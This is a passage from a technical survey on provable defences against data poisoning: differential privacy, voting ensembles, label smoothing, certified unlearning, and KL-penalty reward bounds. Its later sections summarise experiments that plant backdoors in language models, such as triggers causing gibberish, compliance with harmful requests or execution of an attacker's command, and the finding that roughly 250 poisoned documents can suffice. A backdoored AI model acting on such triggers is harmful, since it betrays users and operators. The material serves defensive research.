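3. Add up the clipped gradients, then add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every component of the sum.
4. Divide by the expected batch size and take a step of size α.

Suppose a model has one parameter, C = 1 and σ = 2, and the gradients in a batch are 0.5, −0.2, 0.3 and 8. Clipping cuts the last gradient to 1, which reduces the sum from 8.6 to 1.6. Without the fourth example, the sum would be 0.6. The noise makes these two cases hard to tell apart. A noisy sum of 3.1, for instance, is only 1.65 times as likely with the fourth example as without it. The ratio is higher for very large sums, but these are rare, and δ allows for them.

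The proof assumes that an observer sees the parameters after every step, so it only has to compare single steps that start from the same parameters. On the two datasets, these steps differ only by the changed example's clipped gradient, which the noise partly hides. The proof works for non-convex losses because it doesn't need to track the distance between two full runs. Each step reveals a little more about the example, so longer training needs more noise for the same guarantee.

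Every parameter receives noise, so large models need very large batches. *VaultGemma* (VaultGemma Team, 2025) reports pre-training a language model with 1 billion parameters using σ = 0.61 and batches of about 518,000 text sequences. After division by the batch size, the noise vector has a length of about 0.04C, while the average gradient can be as long as C. With batches of 1,000 sequences, the noise would be about 19C long, far longer than the average gradient.

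### Protection against several poisoned examples

Changing one example can multiply the probability of an outcome by up to e^ε, so an attacker who changes k examples can multiply it by up to e^(kε). This limit is about 2.7 for ten examples at ε = 0.1 and about 20 for three examples at ε = 1.

Suppose δ = 0 and training on clean data has a 0.001 probability of producing a model with a certain backdoor. At ε = 0.1, ten poisoned examples can raise this probability to at most 0.0027. With 70 poisoned examples, the bound exceeds 1 and no longer limits the probability. At ε = 1, this happens with only seven.

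*Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) expresses the same limit in terms of a loss that the attacker tries to minimize, such as the squared distance between the trained parameters and the attacker's target parameters. The attacker knows the data and the training procedure but not the random noise. If δ = 0, changing k examples cannot reduce the expected loss below e^(−kε) times its value on clean data. At ε = 0.1, the attacker must therefore change at least 7 examples to halve the expected loss and at least 47 to reduce it to a hundredth of its original value. A positive δ weakens the guarantee, and the attacker may be able to reduce the loss to zero.

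Ma and colleagues also attacked two simpler private methods, which add noise to the objective or to the final parameters. The attacks worked when they poisoned enough examples, but they did less damage than the theoretical bound allows, so either the bound is loose or better attacks exist.

VaultGemma's guarantee has ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) applies a rule under which δ grows to ke^(kε)δ for k examples. With three poisoned sequences, the factor e^(kε) would be about 400. With eleven, the δ term alone exceeds 1, so the rule gives no limit. The training data could also include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee applies to each copy separately. More exact calculations might give a somewhat better result, but a guarantee that protects one person's record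 well can offer little protection against a small group of poisoned documents.

### Splitting the data and taking a vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) limits the influence of each example without adding noise. A fixed rule, called a hash function, assigns each example to one of several groups according to its content. The method trains a separate model on each group, and the models vote on every prediction. Adding or deleting a training example changes only one group and therefore at most one vote. This limit requires deterministic training, so the method sorts the examples in each group and fixes the random seed.

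Suppose 1,000 models vote 620 to 380 for class A over class B. Each poisoned model can switch its vote from A to B, which reduces A's lead of 240 by 2. After 119 switches, A still wins by 501 to 499. One more produces a tie, which A may lose under the tie-breaking rule. Adding or deleting up to 119 examples therefore cannot change the answer. Altering an example is equivalent to deleting it and adding another, which can affect two models, so the limit for altered examples is 59.

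This guarantee requires no assumption about the loss. It holds even if a single poisoned example completely controls a model, however far that model's parameters move.

The disadvantage is that each model learns from only a small part of the data. Levine and Feizi obtained these results on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, where the median guarantee is the number of added or deleted examples at which the vote is still provably correct for half of the test images:

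| Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median guarantee | Total training time on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 | 75 minutes |
| 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 | 145 minutes |
| 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None | 300 minutes |

Handwritten digits are much easier to learn from a few examples. With 3,000 models, each trained on about 20 digits, the average model was right only half the time, but the models' vote was 93.4 per cent accurate and had a median guarantee of 509.

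If the attacker can change only labels, all the models can share features learned from the full set of unlabelled images. Sharing these features raised the accuracy of 1,000 models on CIFAR-10 to 89.0 per cent and the median guarantee to 392 flipped labels.

Voting can also protect against backdoors. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that this requires assuming the trigger would not fool models trained without poisoned data.

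### Improving the vote

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) divides the data into smaller groups and trains each model on several of them. A poisoned example then affects several models, but some of these may already vote against the winning class, so changing their votes helps the attacker less. Counting the votes exactly can therefore prove that a prediction withstands more poisoned examples.

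*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if learning a task takes n clean examples, a dataset of N examples can tolerate only on the order of N/n poisoned ones. If so, voting among models is optimal up to a constant factor, provided each model learns from as few examples as possible.

The original guarantee is conservative, however, because it assumes that one flipped label can change any model's vote. Suppose ten models vote 7 to 3, and changing any model's vote takes at least 20 flipped labels. An attacker must change two votes to force a tie, which takes at least 40 flips. The result is therefore safe against 39 flips, but the original method guarantees it against only one.

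Mohgaonkar and colleagues use this idea to combine certificates for individual models. On CIFAR-10, they guaranteed a median of 219 flips with 10 models, compared with 173 with 1,000 models. On handwritten digits, the median was 356 with 12 models and 82 with 1,200. In several experiments, a single model trained on all the data had higher certified accuracy than a vote. Splitting the data among more models is therefore not always safer when the individual models are already robust. These figures again come from certificates for infinitely wide networks.

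*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends voting to networks of linked items, where examples are not independent. The method still works if each link or label belongs to one group and the attacker cannot move it to another group by changing other data.

### Averaging over random label flips

*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) protects a classifier from an attacker's label flips by adding random ones. In principle, the method flips each training label with probability q, trains a classifier, and repeats this for every possible pattern of flips. It then returns the prediction that is most probable under the random flips. If an attacker flips only a few labels, the random flips make the clean and altered datasets hard to tell apart, much as noise does in differential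 privacy.

For two classes, let p be the probability of the winning prediction. The answer cannot change if the attacker flips at most r labels, where

r ≤ ln(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) ln(q/(1 − q)))

With q = 0.3 and p = 0.99, this guarantees that up to 4 flips won't change the answer. Extending the guarantee to 100 flips would require the losing prediction to have a probability below about 10⁻³⁰, which is too small to verify by sampling any feasible number of training runs.

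Least-squares classification avoids this problem because its predictions are linear in the labels. Rosenfeld and colleagues can therefore bound p for all patterns of label flips at once, without retraining or random sampling. The input features must come from a model trained on other data or without labels, because otherwise wrong labels could corrupt them.

In a test on 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish, an attacker could change an unprotected classifier's prediction for more than 99 per cent of test images by flipping at most 23 labels. With random label flips at a rate of 0.0001, the classifier was provably correct on 81.3 per cent of test images under the same attack. More general noise can reduce accuracy. In distinguishing handwritten ones from sevens, the protected classifier was 94.5 per cent accurate, compared with 99.1 per cent for an unprotected network.

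### Removing data from a trained model

Sometimes a developer needs to remove an example's influence after training, because its owner asks for deletion or because it turns out to be poisoned. Retraining without the example removes its influence completely but can take a lot of computation. Certified unlearning instead changes the existing model so that the probability of any outcome is nearly the same as after retraining, with ε and δ bounding the difference as they do in differential privacy. *Position* (2026) argues that developers should reserve the word "unlearning" for methods that aim to match a retrained model, and not use it for methods that only stop a language model from producing certain answers.

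Parameters close to those of a model retrained without an example can still reveal that the example was in the original training data. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, describe a linear model in which one weight is zero unless a particular example was in the training data, so even a tiny non-zero weight shows that the example was included.

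Random noise can hide the remaining difference. If the two parameter vectors are at most Δ apart, and ε is no greater than 1, it suffices to add Gaussian noise to each parameter with standard deviation

(Δ/ε)√(2 ln(1.25/δ))

For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the noise added to each parameter has a standard deviation of about 4.8Δ, where Δ is the bound on how far changing one example can move the parameter vector. In a model with 20,000 parameters, the noise moves the vector by about 685Δ. Keeping the model accurate therefore requires a tight bound.

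Guo and colleagues' method for linear models with a convex loss and weight decay works as follows:

1. Add a random linear term to the objective before training.
2. When a deletion request arrives, update the parameters with the influence-function formula.
3. Bound the gradient of the remaining data's objective at the new parameters. By the gradient-gap bound, this also limits the distance to the retrained minimum.
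4. Add this bound to those from earlier deletions. Retrain when the total exceeds what the random term can hide.

For least squares, the update is exact and needs no noise. In a test on a million scene images, with features from a publicly trained network, a deletion took 0.48 seconds, compared with 124 seconds for retraining. Supporting more than 10,000 deletions before retraining reduced accuracy from 88.6 to 83.3 per cent.

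A differentially private model satisfies the unlearning guarantee for one example without any update. Differential privacy must hide every possible change to every possible dataset, but unlearning only requires the model to match one retrained on the remaining data. *Less Noise, Same Certificate* (2026) shows that noise based on this narrower requirement is enough and can leave the model more accurate.

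### Unlearning in neural networks

*A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a 2024 method that extends the influence-function update to neural networks by damping the Hessian. Koloskova and colleagues point out that the method's guarantee requires knowing the smallest Hessian eigenvalue at a unique best model, which developers rarely know.

Koloskova and colleagues instead make no assumption about the loss. They first shrink the parameter vector to a maximum length C₀, so that the original and retrained models start at most 2C₀ apart. They then fine-tune on the remaining data, clipping the gradients and adding noise at each step. Clipping limits how much farther apart the two models can move, and spreading the noise over many steps reduces the amount each step needs. Ordinary fine-tuning then restores some of the lost accuracy.

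They deleted 10 per cent of CIFAR-10 from a network with 20,000 parameters, at ε = 1. Unlearning took 10 passes through the data to reach 40 per cent accuracy, compared with 18 for retraining from scratch. The advantage was smaller at 50 per cent accuracy, which took 23 passes compared with 30. They also tested a small network that classified CIFAR-100 images using features from a publicly trained model. Unlearning reached 60 per cent accuracy in 32 passes, only two fewer than retraining. DP-SGD never exceeded 20 per cent, even with a much weaker guarantee of ε = 50, because its guarantee had to cover the whole deleted group in advance.

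For larger networks, the noise can destroy what the model has learned. When Dolgova and Stich (2026) applied the method to a small image transformer in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, the model's accuracy fell from 88 to below 20 per cent and did not recover after 300 steps of fine-tuning.

They argue that this results from requiring too strong a guarantee. A certificate that holds for any two starting models must also hold for a randomly initialised one. If unlearning produced an accurate model in a few steps, the same steps would produce a nearly equally accurate model from random parameters. That would be a faster way of retraining, so a method with this certificate cannot be both accurate and much faster than the best retraining.

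Dolgova and Stich therefore base the noise on an estimate of the actual distance between the original and retrained models. They train ten matched pairs of models with the same seeds and data order, replace the deleted examples in one member of each pair, and measure how far apart the parameters end up. They add noise to one block of parameter directions at a time. After deleting one class of CIFAR-10, their model had a test accuracy of 83.4 per cent, compared with 86.1 per cent after retraining, and the procedure took 0.85 minutes instead of 46.4.

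The resulting certificate depends on the distance estimate. If the true distance is larger, the stated ε is too small, although the developer can recalculate ε later without repeating the unlearning. The estimate also applies only to similar deletions and training settings. Retraining takes 46.4 minutes, so ten matched pairs would probably take far longer than a single deletion saves. The method makes more sense for a developer who expects many similar requests.

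### Guarantees, accuracy and cost

These results are for CIFAR-10, where a good ordinary network exceeds 95 per cent accuracy. The networks and kinds of attack differ, so the table can't be used to rank the methods.

| Method | Guarantee | Accuracy | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD, ε = 1 | k changed examples multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^k, apart from the δ term | 56.4% | One run with large batches and a separate gradient for each example |
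| Vote of 50 models | Median of 9 added or deleted examples | 70.2% | 75 minutes |
| Vote of 1,000 models with shared features | Median of 392 flipped labels | 89.0% | 5.5 hours, plus learning the features |
| Random label flips | Half of test images provably correct after 175 flipped labels | At least 50% | About the same as ordinary linear classification |
| Unlearning with an estimated distance | Nearly the same outcomes as retraining, if the estimate is right | 83.4% | 0.85 minutes per deletion, plus estimating the distance |

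The DP-SGD figure comes from *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026), which also lists an accuracy of 81.4 per cent under the weakest privacy guarantee it compares. The paper's own method reaches 83.0 per cent at ε = 1. It protects the images but not their labels, so its guarantee does not limit the effect of label-flipping attacks.

Among these methods, only DP-SGD has produced a language model with a guarantee that covers all of its pre-training. Training VaultGemma this way took 100,000 steps on 2,048 chips. On a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, it scored 39.1 per cent, compared with 61.0 per cent for the similar-sized Gemma 3. On trivia questions, it scored 11.2 per cent, compared with 39.8 per cent for Gemma 3. Its developers judge it about as capable as ordinary models from five years earlier. They prompted it with the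 openings of about a million training passages and found no case where it reproduced the continuation, while every ordinary Gemma model they tested had memorised some text.

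## How many poisoned documents change a language model

VaultGemma's privacy guarantee covers only a few poisoned sequences. Ordinary language models have no such guarantee, so only experiments can show how many poisoned documents it takes to change them. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) lists several things such experiments can measure, including how often the attack succeeds, how well the model performs on clean inputs, how much data the attacker must alter, and how long the effect lasts.

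Earlier studies of pre-training poisoning assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data. This assumption is demanding for large models, because 0.1 per cent of a 260-billion-token dataset is 260 million tokens. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on the percentage of poisoned data or the number of poisoned documents.

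### The same count at every size

The experiments used models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research found to use computation efficiently. The two smaller sizes were also trained on half and on twice as much data. Each of these eight set-ups was run with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random, and with three random seeds for each number of documents. This made 72 models, trained on 6 to 260 billion tokens.

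The poisoned documents taught the model a backdoor, which makes it write gibberish when a certain phrase appears in its input. The researchers measured how much the phrase raised the perplexity of the output, which is high when the text is improbable. At an increase of 50, the text is visibly broken. The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 per cent of the standard dataset for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 per cent of the dataset for the largest.

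Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed, and a formula they fitted to the results implies an increase of about three. For GPT-3.5-turbo and a backdoor that switches the language of the answer, success passed 80 per cent at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for all three dataset sizes. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), which used another kind of trigger, 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate of 91 per cent. Larger models may need fewer poisoned examples. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), a model with 7 billion parameters needed fewer than one with 1.5 billion.

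These counts refer to documents that reach the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimate that about 0.13 per cent of attempts to add text to web pages would survive crawling and filtering. At that rate, getting 250 poisoned documents into the training data would take about 190,000 attempts. The estimate relies on one openly published filtering procedure, and other procedures may remove more or less.

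### Why the size of the dataset can cancel out

The bounds for one replaced example shrink as 1/n, so a constant count seems to contradict them. For a single pass through the data, which is how developers usually pre-train, the conflict disappears. Souly and colleagues do not make this argument. It is an inference from the convex bound, which limits the expected movement after replacing k examples to (2Lk/n) Σ αₜ. One pass in batches of b examples takes n/b steps, so with a constant step size α the bound becomes

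(2Lk/n)(αn/b) = 2Lkα/b

The dataset size n cancels because in a larger dataset each poisoned example is a smaller share of the data, but the run is longer by the same factor. Each poisoned example still appears in one batch, where it changes the update by at most 2αL/b. If the loss is convex but not strongly convex, later updates need not undo that change.

Under strong convexity, later clean steps shrink the displacement caused by poisoned examples. A displacement made s steps before the end shrinks by the factor (1 − αμ)ˢ, and the bound on the total is 2Lk/(μn). With Lipschitz constant L = 1, step size α = 0.01, batch size b = 100 and k = 250 poisoned examples, the convex bound is 0.05 for a dataset of any size. If the strong convexity constant μ is 0.1, the strongly convex bound is 0.005 for a million examples and 0.0005 for ten million. The bound falls because clean training largely erases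 displacements older than a few thousand steps, and fewer of the 250 poisoned examples appear in the last few thousand steps of the longer run.

A backdoor probably resembles the convex case, because clean text hardly ever contains the trigger. The earlier example of a rare word shows this exactly. Its weight w starts at zero, the poisoned examples have loss ½(w − 1)², and the clean examples do not depend on w. If no batch contains more than one poisoned example, k of them bring the weight to

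w = 1 − (1 − α/b)ᵏ

With α/b = 0.01, w reaches 0.63 after 100 poisoned examples and 0.92 after 250, whether they are mixed with a million clean examples or a billion. Weight decay would shrink w towards zero at every step, so w would then also depend on how many clean examples separate the poisoned ones.

This argument shows only that a constant number of poisoned documents is compatible with the bounds. An upper limit on how far the parameters move can't explain why 250 documents are enough and 100 are not, or which behaviour changes. Pre-training is also not convex, and matched runs move apart while processing the same text. The optimisers used for language models rescale the gradient, so their steps are not proportional to it. The ratio α/b may also vary with model size. Developers often give larger models larger batches and smaller steps, which should weaken each document's effect, but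 larger models also learn more from each example, which may offset this.

### Where the experiments agree with the argument

If the bound reflects what happens in practice, larger steps should reduce the number of poisoned examples needed. When Souly and colleagues raised the learning rate of GPT-3.5-turbo sixteenfold, the number needed for 80 per cent success fell from 90 to 20. It fell as expected, but would have dropped to about 6 if it were inversely proportional to the learning rate. In Llama, poisoned examples placed at the end of fine-tuning were much less effective when the step size declined towards zero than when it stayed constant.

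The amount of clean data a model has already processed should not affect how much poisoned data it takes to change it. To test this, the researchers took checkpoints of the language model Pythia-6.9B after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches and trained each on poisoned batches with the same step size. Four poisoned batches were enough for a high attack success rate at all three checkpoints.

The convex bound depends only on the total number of poisoned examples, but more were needed when each batch contained more of them. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data. Gradient clipping and rescaling may contribute, since both limit how far a single batch can move the parameters.

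The order of the data also mattered. Twenty poisoned examples were enough at the start of Llama's fine-tuning but not at the end, even though the step size was constant. If the loss were strongly convex, the later examples should have had more effect, because clean training had less time to undo them. The researchers have no good explanation. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe poison at the start as mostly ineffective, so this result is uncertain.

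### How backdoors fade

Further training on clean data weakens a backdoor, often slowly. Souly and colleagues trained Pythia on five poisoned batches near the end of its schedule, then on clean data for the remaining 1,000 or so steps. The backdoor's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps. A decline of this kind is about as large between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000.

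*The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training* (2026) instead assumes that each clean step removes a fixed proportion of the remaining success rate, which gives exponential decay, as in a strongly convex loss with the same curvature in every direction. When curvatures vary widely, the steep directions recover first and the flat ones take far longer, so the overall decline is slower than exponential. Language models have many flat directions, which could explain the Pythia result, though nobody has tested this directly.

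A high success rate just after poisoning does not show how long a backdoor will last. In three Pythia runs with the poison mixed into the data in different ways, the success rate was close to 100 per cent when clean training began, but then fell at different speeds. One run declined faster than another at first but had the higher success rate of the two after 3,000 steps.

Fine-tuning on 100,000 clean examples reduced the success of Llama's backdoor almost to zero. Training directly against the unwanted behaviour took far less data. For the backdoor that switched answers from English to German, fine-tuning GPT-3.5-turbo on about 100 German questions with English answers brought success below 30 per cent. In Pythia, 2,000 such examples brought it almost to zero. A developer can do this only if the unwanted behaviour is known or happens to resemble something that safety training already covers.

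### When 250 documents are not enough

Souly and colleagues measured gibberish output, which is easy for a model to learn, and they measured it before any further training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a harder case in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned the pre-training data of models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then used clean data to train the models as agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the finished agent run a command the attacker had chosen.

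With 250 poisoned documents, the attack never worked at any of the three sizes. For one of the two triggers they tested, these are the shares of prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts produced the command:

| Poisoned documents | 0.6 billion parameters, 15 billion tokens | 1.7 billion parameters, 40 billion tokens | 4 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 0.1% | – | 1.4% |
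| 50,000 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |

Each figure in the table comes from a single run, and results vary widely between runs by chance. When 0.1 per cent of the data was poisoned, three runs of the largest model gave results from 3.8 to 20.0 per cent. The table is therefore not enough to tell whether this behaviour takes a constant number of poisoned documents.

The number of documents is also an imprecise measure. Hu and colleagues used documents averaging about 200 tokens, compared with 1,680 for Souly and colleagues, so 2,500 of the shorter documents contain roughly as many tokens as 250 of the longer ones. Even at equal token counts, the command backdoor was far weaker. The experiments don't show whether this was because the behaviour was more complex or because clean training followed.

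Graf and colleagues studied a change with no trigger, a preference for one of two competing brands. They trained models on about 40 tokens per parameter and fixed the poisoned share, so larger models received more poison. Converting their shares into numbers of tokens makes it possible to compare models that received similar amounts. The table shows the increase in how often the model preferred the promoted brand, in percentage points, before any fine-tuning:

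| Poisoned tokens | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.26–0.28 million | 65 million parameters: 9.5 | 709 million parameters: 11.1 |
| 0.52–0.60 million | 150 million parameters: 16.0 | 1.3 billion parameters: 11.2 |
| 2.6–2.8 million | 65 million parameters: 18.6 | 709 million parameters: 17.6 |
| 5.2–6.0 million | 150 million parameters: 20.1 | 1.3 billion parameters: 18.7 |

In three of the four rows, a model about ten times as large, trained on about ten times as much data, changed by nearly the same amount as the smaller model. This supports the idea that the number of poisoned documents needed is also nearly constant for a different kind of behaviour, although Graf and colleagues do not analyse their results this way.

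The two 2026 studies found opposite effects of model size on how much of the poisoning survives fine-tuning. At a poisoned share of 0.1 per cent, the brand preference kept about 40 per cent of its strength in the smallest model but 14 per cent in the largest. Hu and colleagues found the reverse at the same share. With their more effective trigger, the success rate after all the clean training was 13.1 per cent in the smallest model, 51.9 per cent in the middle one and 92.7 per cent in the largest. All three had trained on the same amount of data, and therefore the same amount of poison. One possible reason for the difference is that clean fine-tuning can shift a general preference directly but rarely involves a specific trigger. This is a guess, because the models, fine-tuning data and measures also differed.

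### Damage to average quality

Poison can also make a model worse in general. For a smooth loss with a well-curved minimum, the first-order formula implies that a small poisoned fraction ε raises the average clean loss only in proportion to ε². Halder and colleagues prove that if the objective depends on ε through a convergent power series near such a minimum, the increase contains only whole-number powers of ε, the lowest of which is generally ε².

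Their pre-training runs did not follow this law. They trained models of five sizes, from 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and paired each poisoned model with a clean one that had the same architecture, amount of data and training schedule. The poison was either random text or answers in the wrong language. The relative increase in perplexity on clean text roughly followed Cεᵃ, where a was not a whole number. Both C and a changed during training and, at the end of the planned schedule, were higher for larger models.

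If the exponent a is 1.5 instead of 2, reducing the poison tenfold cuts the damage only about 32-fold instead of a hundredfold.

Halder and colleagues explain the non-integer powers by the large number of nearly flat directions in the loss:

1. Training for a total time T (the sum of the step sizes) learns directions with curvature well above 1/T and makes little progress along flatter ones.
2. Longer training reaches flatter directions, so the part of the clean signal still to be learned shrinks, in proportion to T^(−β).
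3. Poison can push the parameters a long way along flat directions, so its influence grows, in proportion to T^γ.
4. The damage includes a term proportional to εT^(γ−β), from poison acting on a model that has not finished learning, and one proportional to ε²T^(2γ), from poison alone. The two are of similar size when T is of order ε^(−1/(β+γ)), and the damage is then of order εᵃ, with a = 2β/(β + γ).

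Here β and γ are positive constants that describe the curvature spectrum and the data, not the smoothness and stability constants defined earlier. For example, with β = 0.6 and γ = 0.2, a is 1.5. If very flat directions were rare enough, β would be very large and a would return to 2.

The many very flat directions in the curvature spectrum described earlier support part of this explanation. The rest is a hypothesis. It assumes that the loss is quadratic late in training, that the two power laws hold, and that the training runs happened to be about as long as the balance in step 4 requires. The required length depends on ε, but the experiments used the same length for every ε. At a fixed length, the two terms give a mixture of ε and ε², which can look like an intermediate power over a narrow range. Halder and colleagues argue that a linear term alone does not account for their results, but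 these runs cannot settle the question.

They do prove that non-integer powers occur in a simpler model, a linear regression in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the information. Each example affects only one parameter, and a cap limits the influence of extreme examples. A higher cap preserves more of the clean signal but also lets the poison do more harm, so the best cap depends on ε. The power depends on how much clean data there is for each parameter. For one distribution of extreme values, the power is 0.6 when each parameter has only a few clean examples, so reducing the poison tenfold cuts the damage about fourfold. When each parameter has very many clean examples, the power is 1.33, and the same reduction cuts the damage about 22-fold. If a parameter has few clean examples, a single poisoned one can determine it, so ε controls how many parameters go wrong, whereas plentiful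 clean data dilute the poison's effect on every parameter.

When a trigger never occurs in clean text, the model sees no clean examples of it, which may be why so little poison can install a backdoor without affecting average quality. Suppose that poisoning 1 per cent of the data raises the average clean loss by 0.1. The 250 documents in the 13-billion-parameter model's data would then raise it by about 0.000016 under a linear law and by about 0.000000003 under a quadratic one. Neither change would be noticeable in an ordinary evaluation. Even with 0.1 per cent of the data poisoned, a much higher share, the 4-billion-parameter models that Hu and colleagues trained averaged 58.5 per cent on general benchmarks before fine-tuning, compared with 58.3 per cent for the clean model.

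## When a small change of reward changes the best policy

Editing a reward changes the training objective directly, whereas poisoning data changes it indirectly. In reinforcement learning, a policy π gives the probability π(y) of each possible answer y to a prompt, and a reward r(y) scores each answer. Training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the expected reward, Σ π(y)r(y). This sum is linear in the probabilities, so it has no curvature. Because the gradient-gap bound divides by the curvature, it gives no limit on how far the best policy can move when the reward changes.

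### Nearly tied answers

Suppose a model can give answer A, with a reward of 1.00, or answer B, with a reward of 0.99. The best policy always gives A. Adding 0.02 to the reward for B raises it to 1.01, so the best policy now always gives B. The new policy scores only 0.01 lower on the original reward. The switch is harmless if A and B are equally good, but the reward may leave out an important difference between them, such as whether the answer is honest.

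If two rewards differ by at most δ on every answer, the highest achievable expected reward also differs by at most δ. The best answer stays the same as long as its reward exceeds the next best answer's by more than 2δ. Small changes therefore usually have no effect on the best policy, but when two answers are nearly tied, they can change which one is best.

### A penalty for leaving the reference policy

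Developers often penalise a policy for departing from a reference policy π₀, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The standard measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)), which is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. With a penalty of weight τ, the objective is

Σ π(y)r(y) − τ KL(π‖π₀)

and the best policy is

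π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/τ)/Z, where Z = Σ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/τ)

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving the formula for r(y) and substituting the result into the objective gives τ log Z − τ KL(π‖π\*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is highest when π equals π\*, so π\* maximizes the objective.

Now let the reward change by at most δ on every answer.

1. Each factor exp(r(y)/τ) grows or shrinks by a factor of at most exp(δ/τ).
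2. Z is a weighted sum of these factors, so the same limit applies to it.
3. Each probability is a ratio of the two, so it changes by a factor of at most exp(2δ/τ). Its logarithm changes by at most 2δ/τ.

With δ = 0.1, the probability of any answer changes by a factor of at most 1.22 when τ = 1 and at most 7.4 when τ = 0.1. Only rare answers can come close to this limit. At τ = 0.1, a probability of 0.001 can rise to about 0.0073, but a probability of 0.5 can at most double.

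If the reference policy in the two-answer example gives A and B equal probability, then at τ = 0.1, adding 0.02 to the reward for B lowers the probability of A from 52.5 to 47.5 per cent. At τ = 0.001, the same change lowers it from 99.995 to 0.005 per cent. The penalty removes the jump mathematically, but when the penalty is weak, the probability still changes so steeply with reward that removing the jump makes little practical difference.

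*KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) proves the 2δ/τ bound for any reference policy and uses it as a privacy guarantee. If changing one training record changes the learned reward by at most δ, a single answer drawn from the best policy satisfies differential privacy with ε = 2δ/τ. The paper also bounds the effect of one wrong preference label when the reward is linear in known features. With ten features, 10,000 comparisons that cover the features evenly, reward parameters of length at most 1 and τ = 0.1, flipping one label changes the probability of any answer by a factor of at most about 1.18. This bound approaches 1 as the number of comparisons grows.

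A stronger penalty also lowers expected reward. If the reference policy gives the highest-reward answer with probability p, the penalised policy's expected reward can fall short of the maximum by up to τ log(1/p). For p = 0.001, the possible shortfall is 0.69 at τ = 0.1 and 0.069 at τ = 0.01. Reducing τ tenfold cuts the possible shortfall tenfold but makes the bound on log-probabilities ten times looser.

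*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adds that the KL penalty limits the damage from a wrong reward but does not correct the reward. It also notes that some recent large-scale training runs omit the penalty. For those runs, τ is zero and the bound guarantees nothing.

### The Policy Cliff

*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) analyses sequences of choices. For a language model, each choice is the next token, and a token's value is the total reward that follows if all later choices are the best ones. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, which is less than 1. Changing every reward by at most δ changes these values by at most δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.001, each value can change by up to 0.1, so the best token is certain to remain the best only if its value exceeds every other token's by more than 0.2.

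Xu proves that the best policy changes continuously with the reward as long as every choice has a single best token, both under the original reward and under all rewards close to it. When tokens tie for best, the policy can jump. To show this, Xu takes two tied tokens, raises the value of one by a small amount e, and finds a reward that produces the new values. That reward differs from the original by at most (1 + γ)e, where γ is the discount factor, so an arbitrarily small change in reward can make one token the only best choice. If the policy had divided its probability equally among ten tied tokens, 90 per cent of the probability would move to that token.

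Ties are common when a checker gives 1 to every correct answer and 0 to every wrong one. A small bonus for a certain format, or a small penalty for length, then determines which correct answer earns the most reward. Developers can use this deliberately, but an accidental bonus has the same effect.

When several reward models are used together, Xu assumes that the trained model maximises a weighted average of their rewards. The weights can depend on the text so far but not on the rewards themselves. If no single reward changes by more than δ, the average changes by at most δ, so the same theorems apply. Two answers can tie on the average even when they don't tie on any single reward. Suppose a safety reward scores two answers 0.8 and 0.2, a helpfulness reward scores them 0.2 and 0.8, and both rewards have equal weight. Each answer averages 0.5, so a tiny change in either reward determines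 which answer is better. Xu acknowledges that training on several tasks does not generally produce the best policy for such an average, and that the theorems may fail if the weights shift when the rewards change.

Xu also proves that a bonus for randomness removes the jumps. This bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty with a reference policy that gives every token equal probability. With the bonus, the share of probability that moves at any choice is at most δ/(2τ(1 − γ)). For δ = 0.01 and τ = 0.1, this limit is 5 per cent for a single choice, but with γ = 0.99 it exceeds 100 per cent and so doesn't constrain the change.

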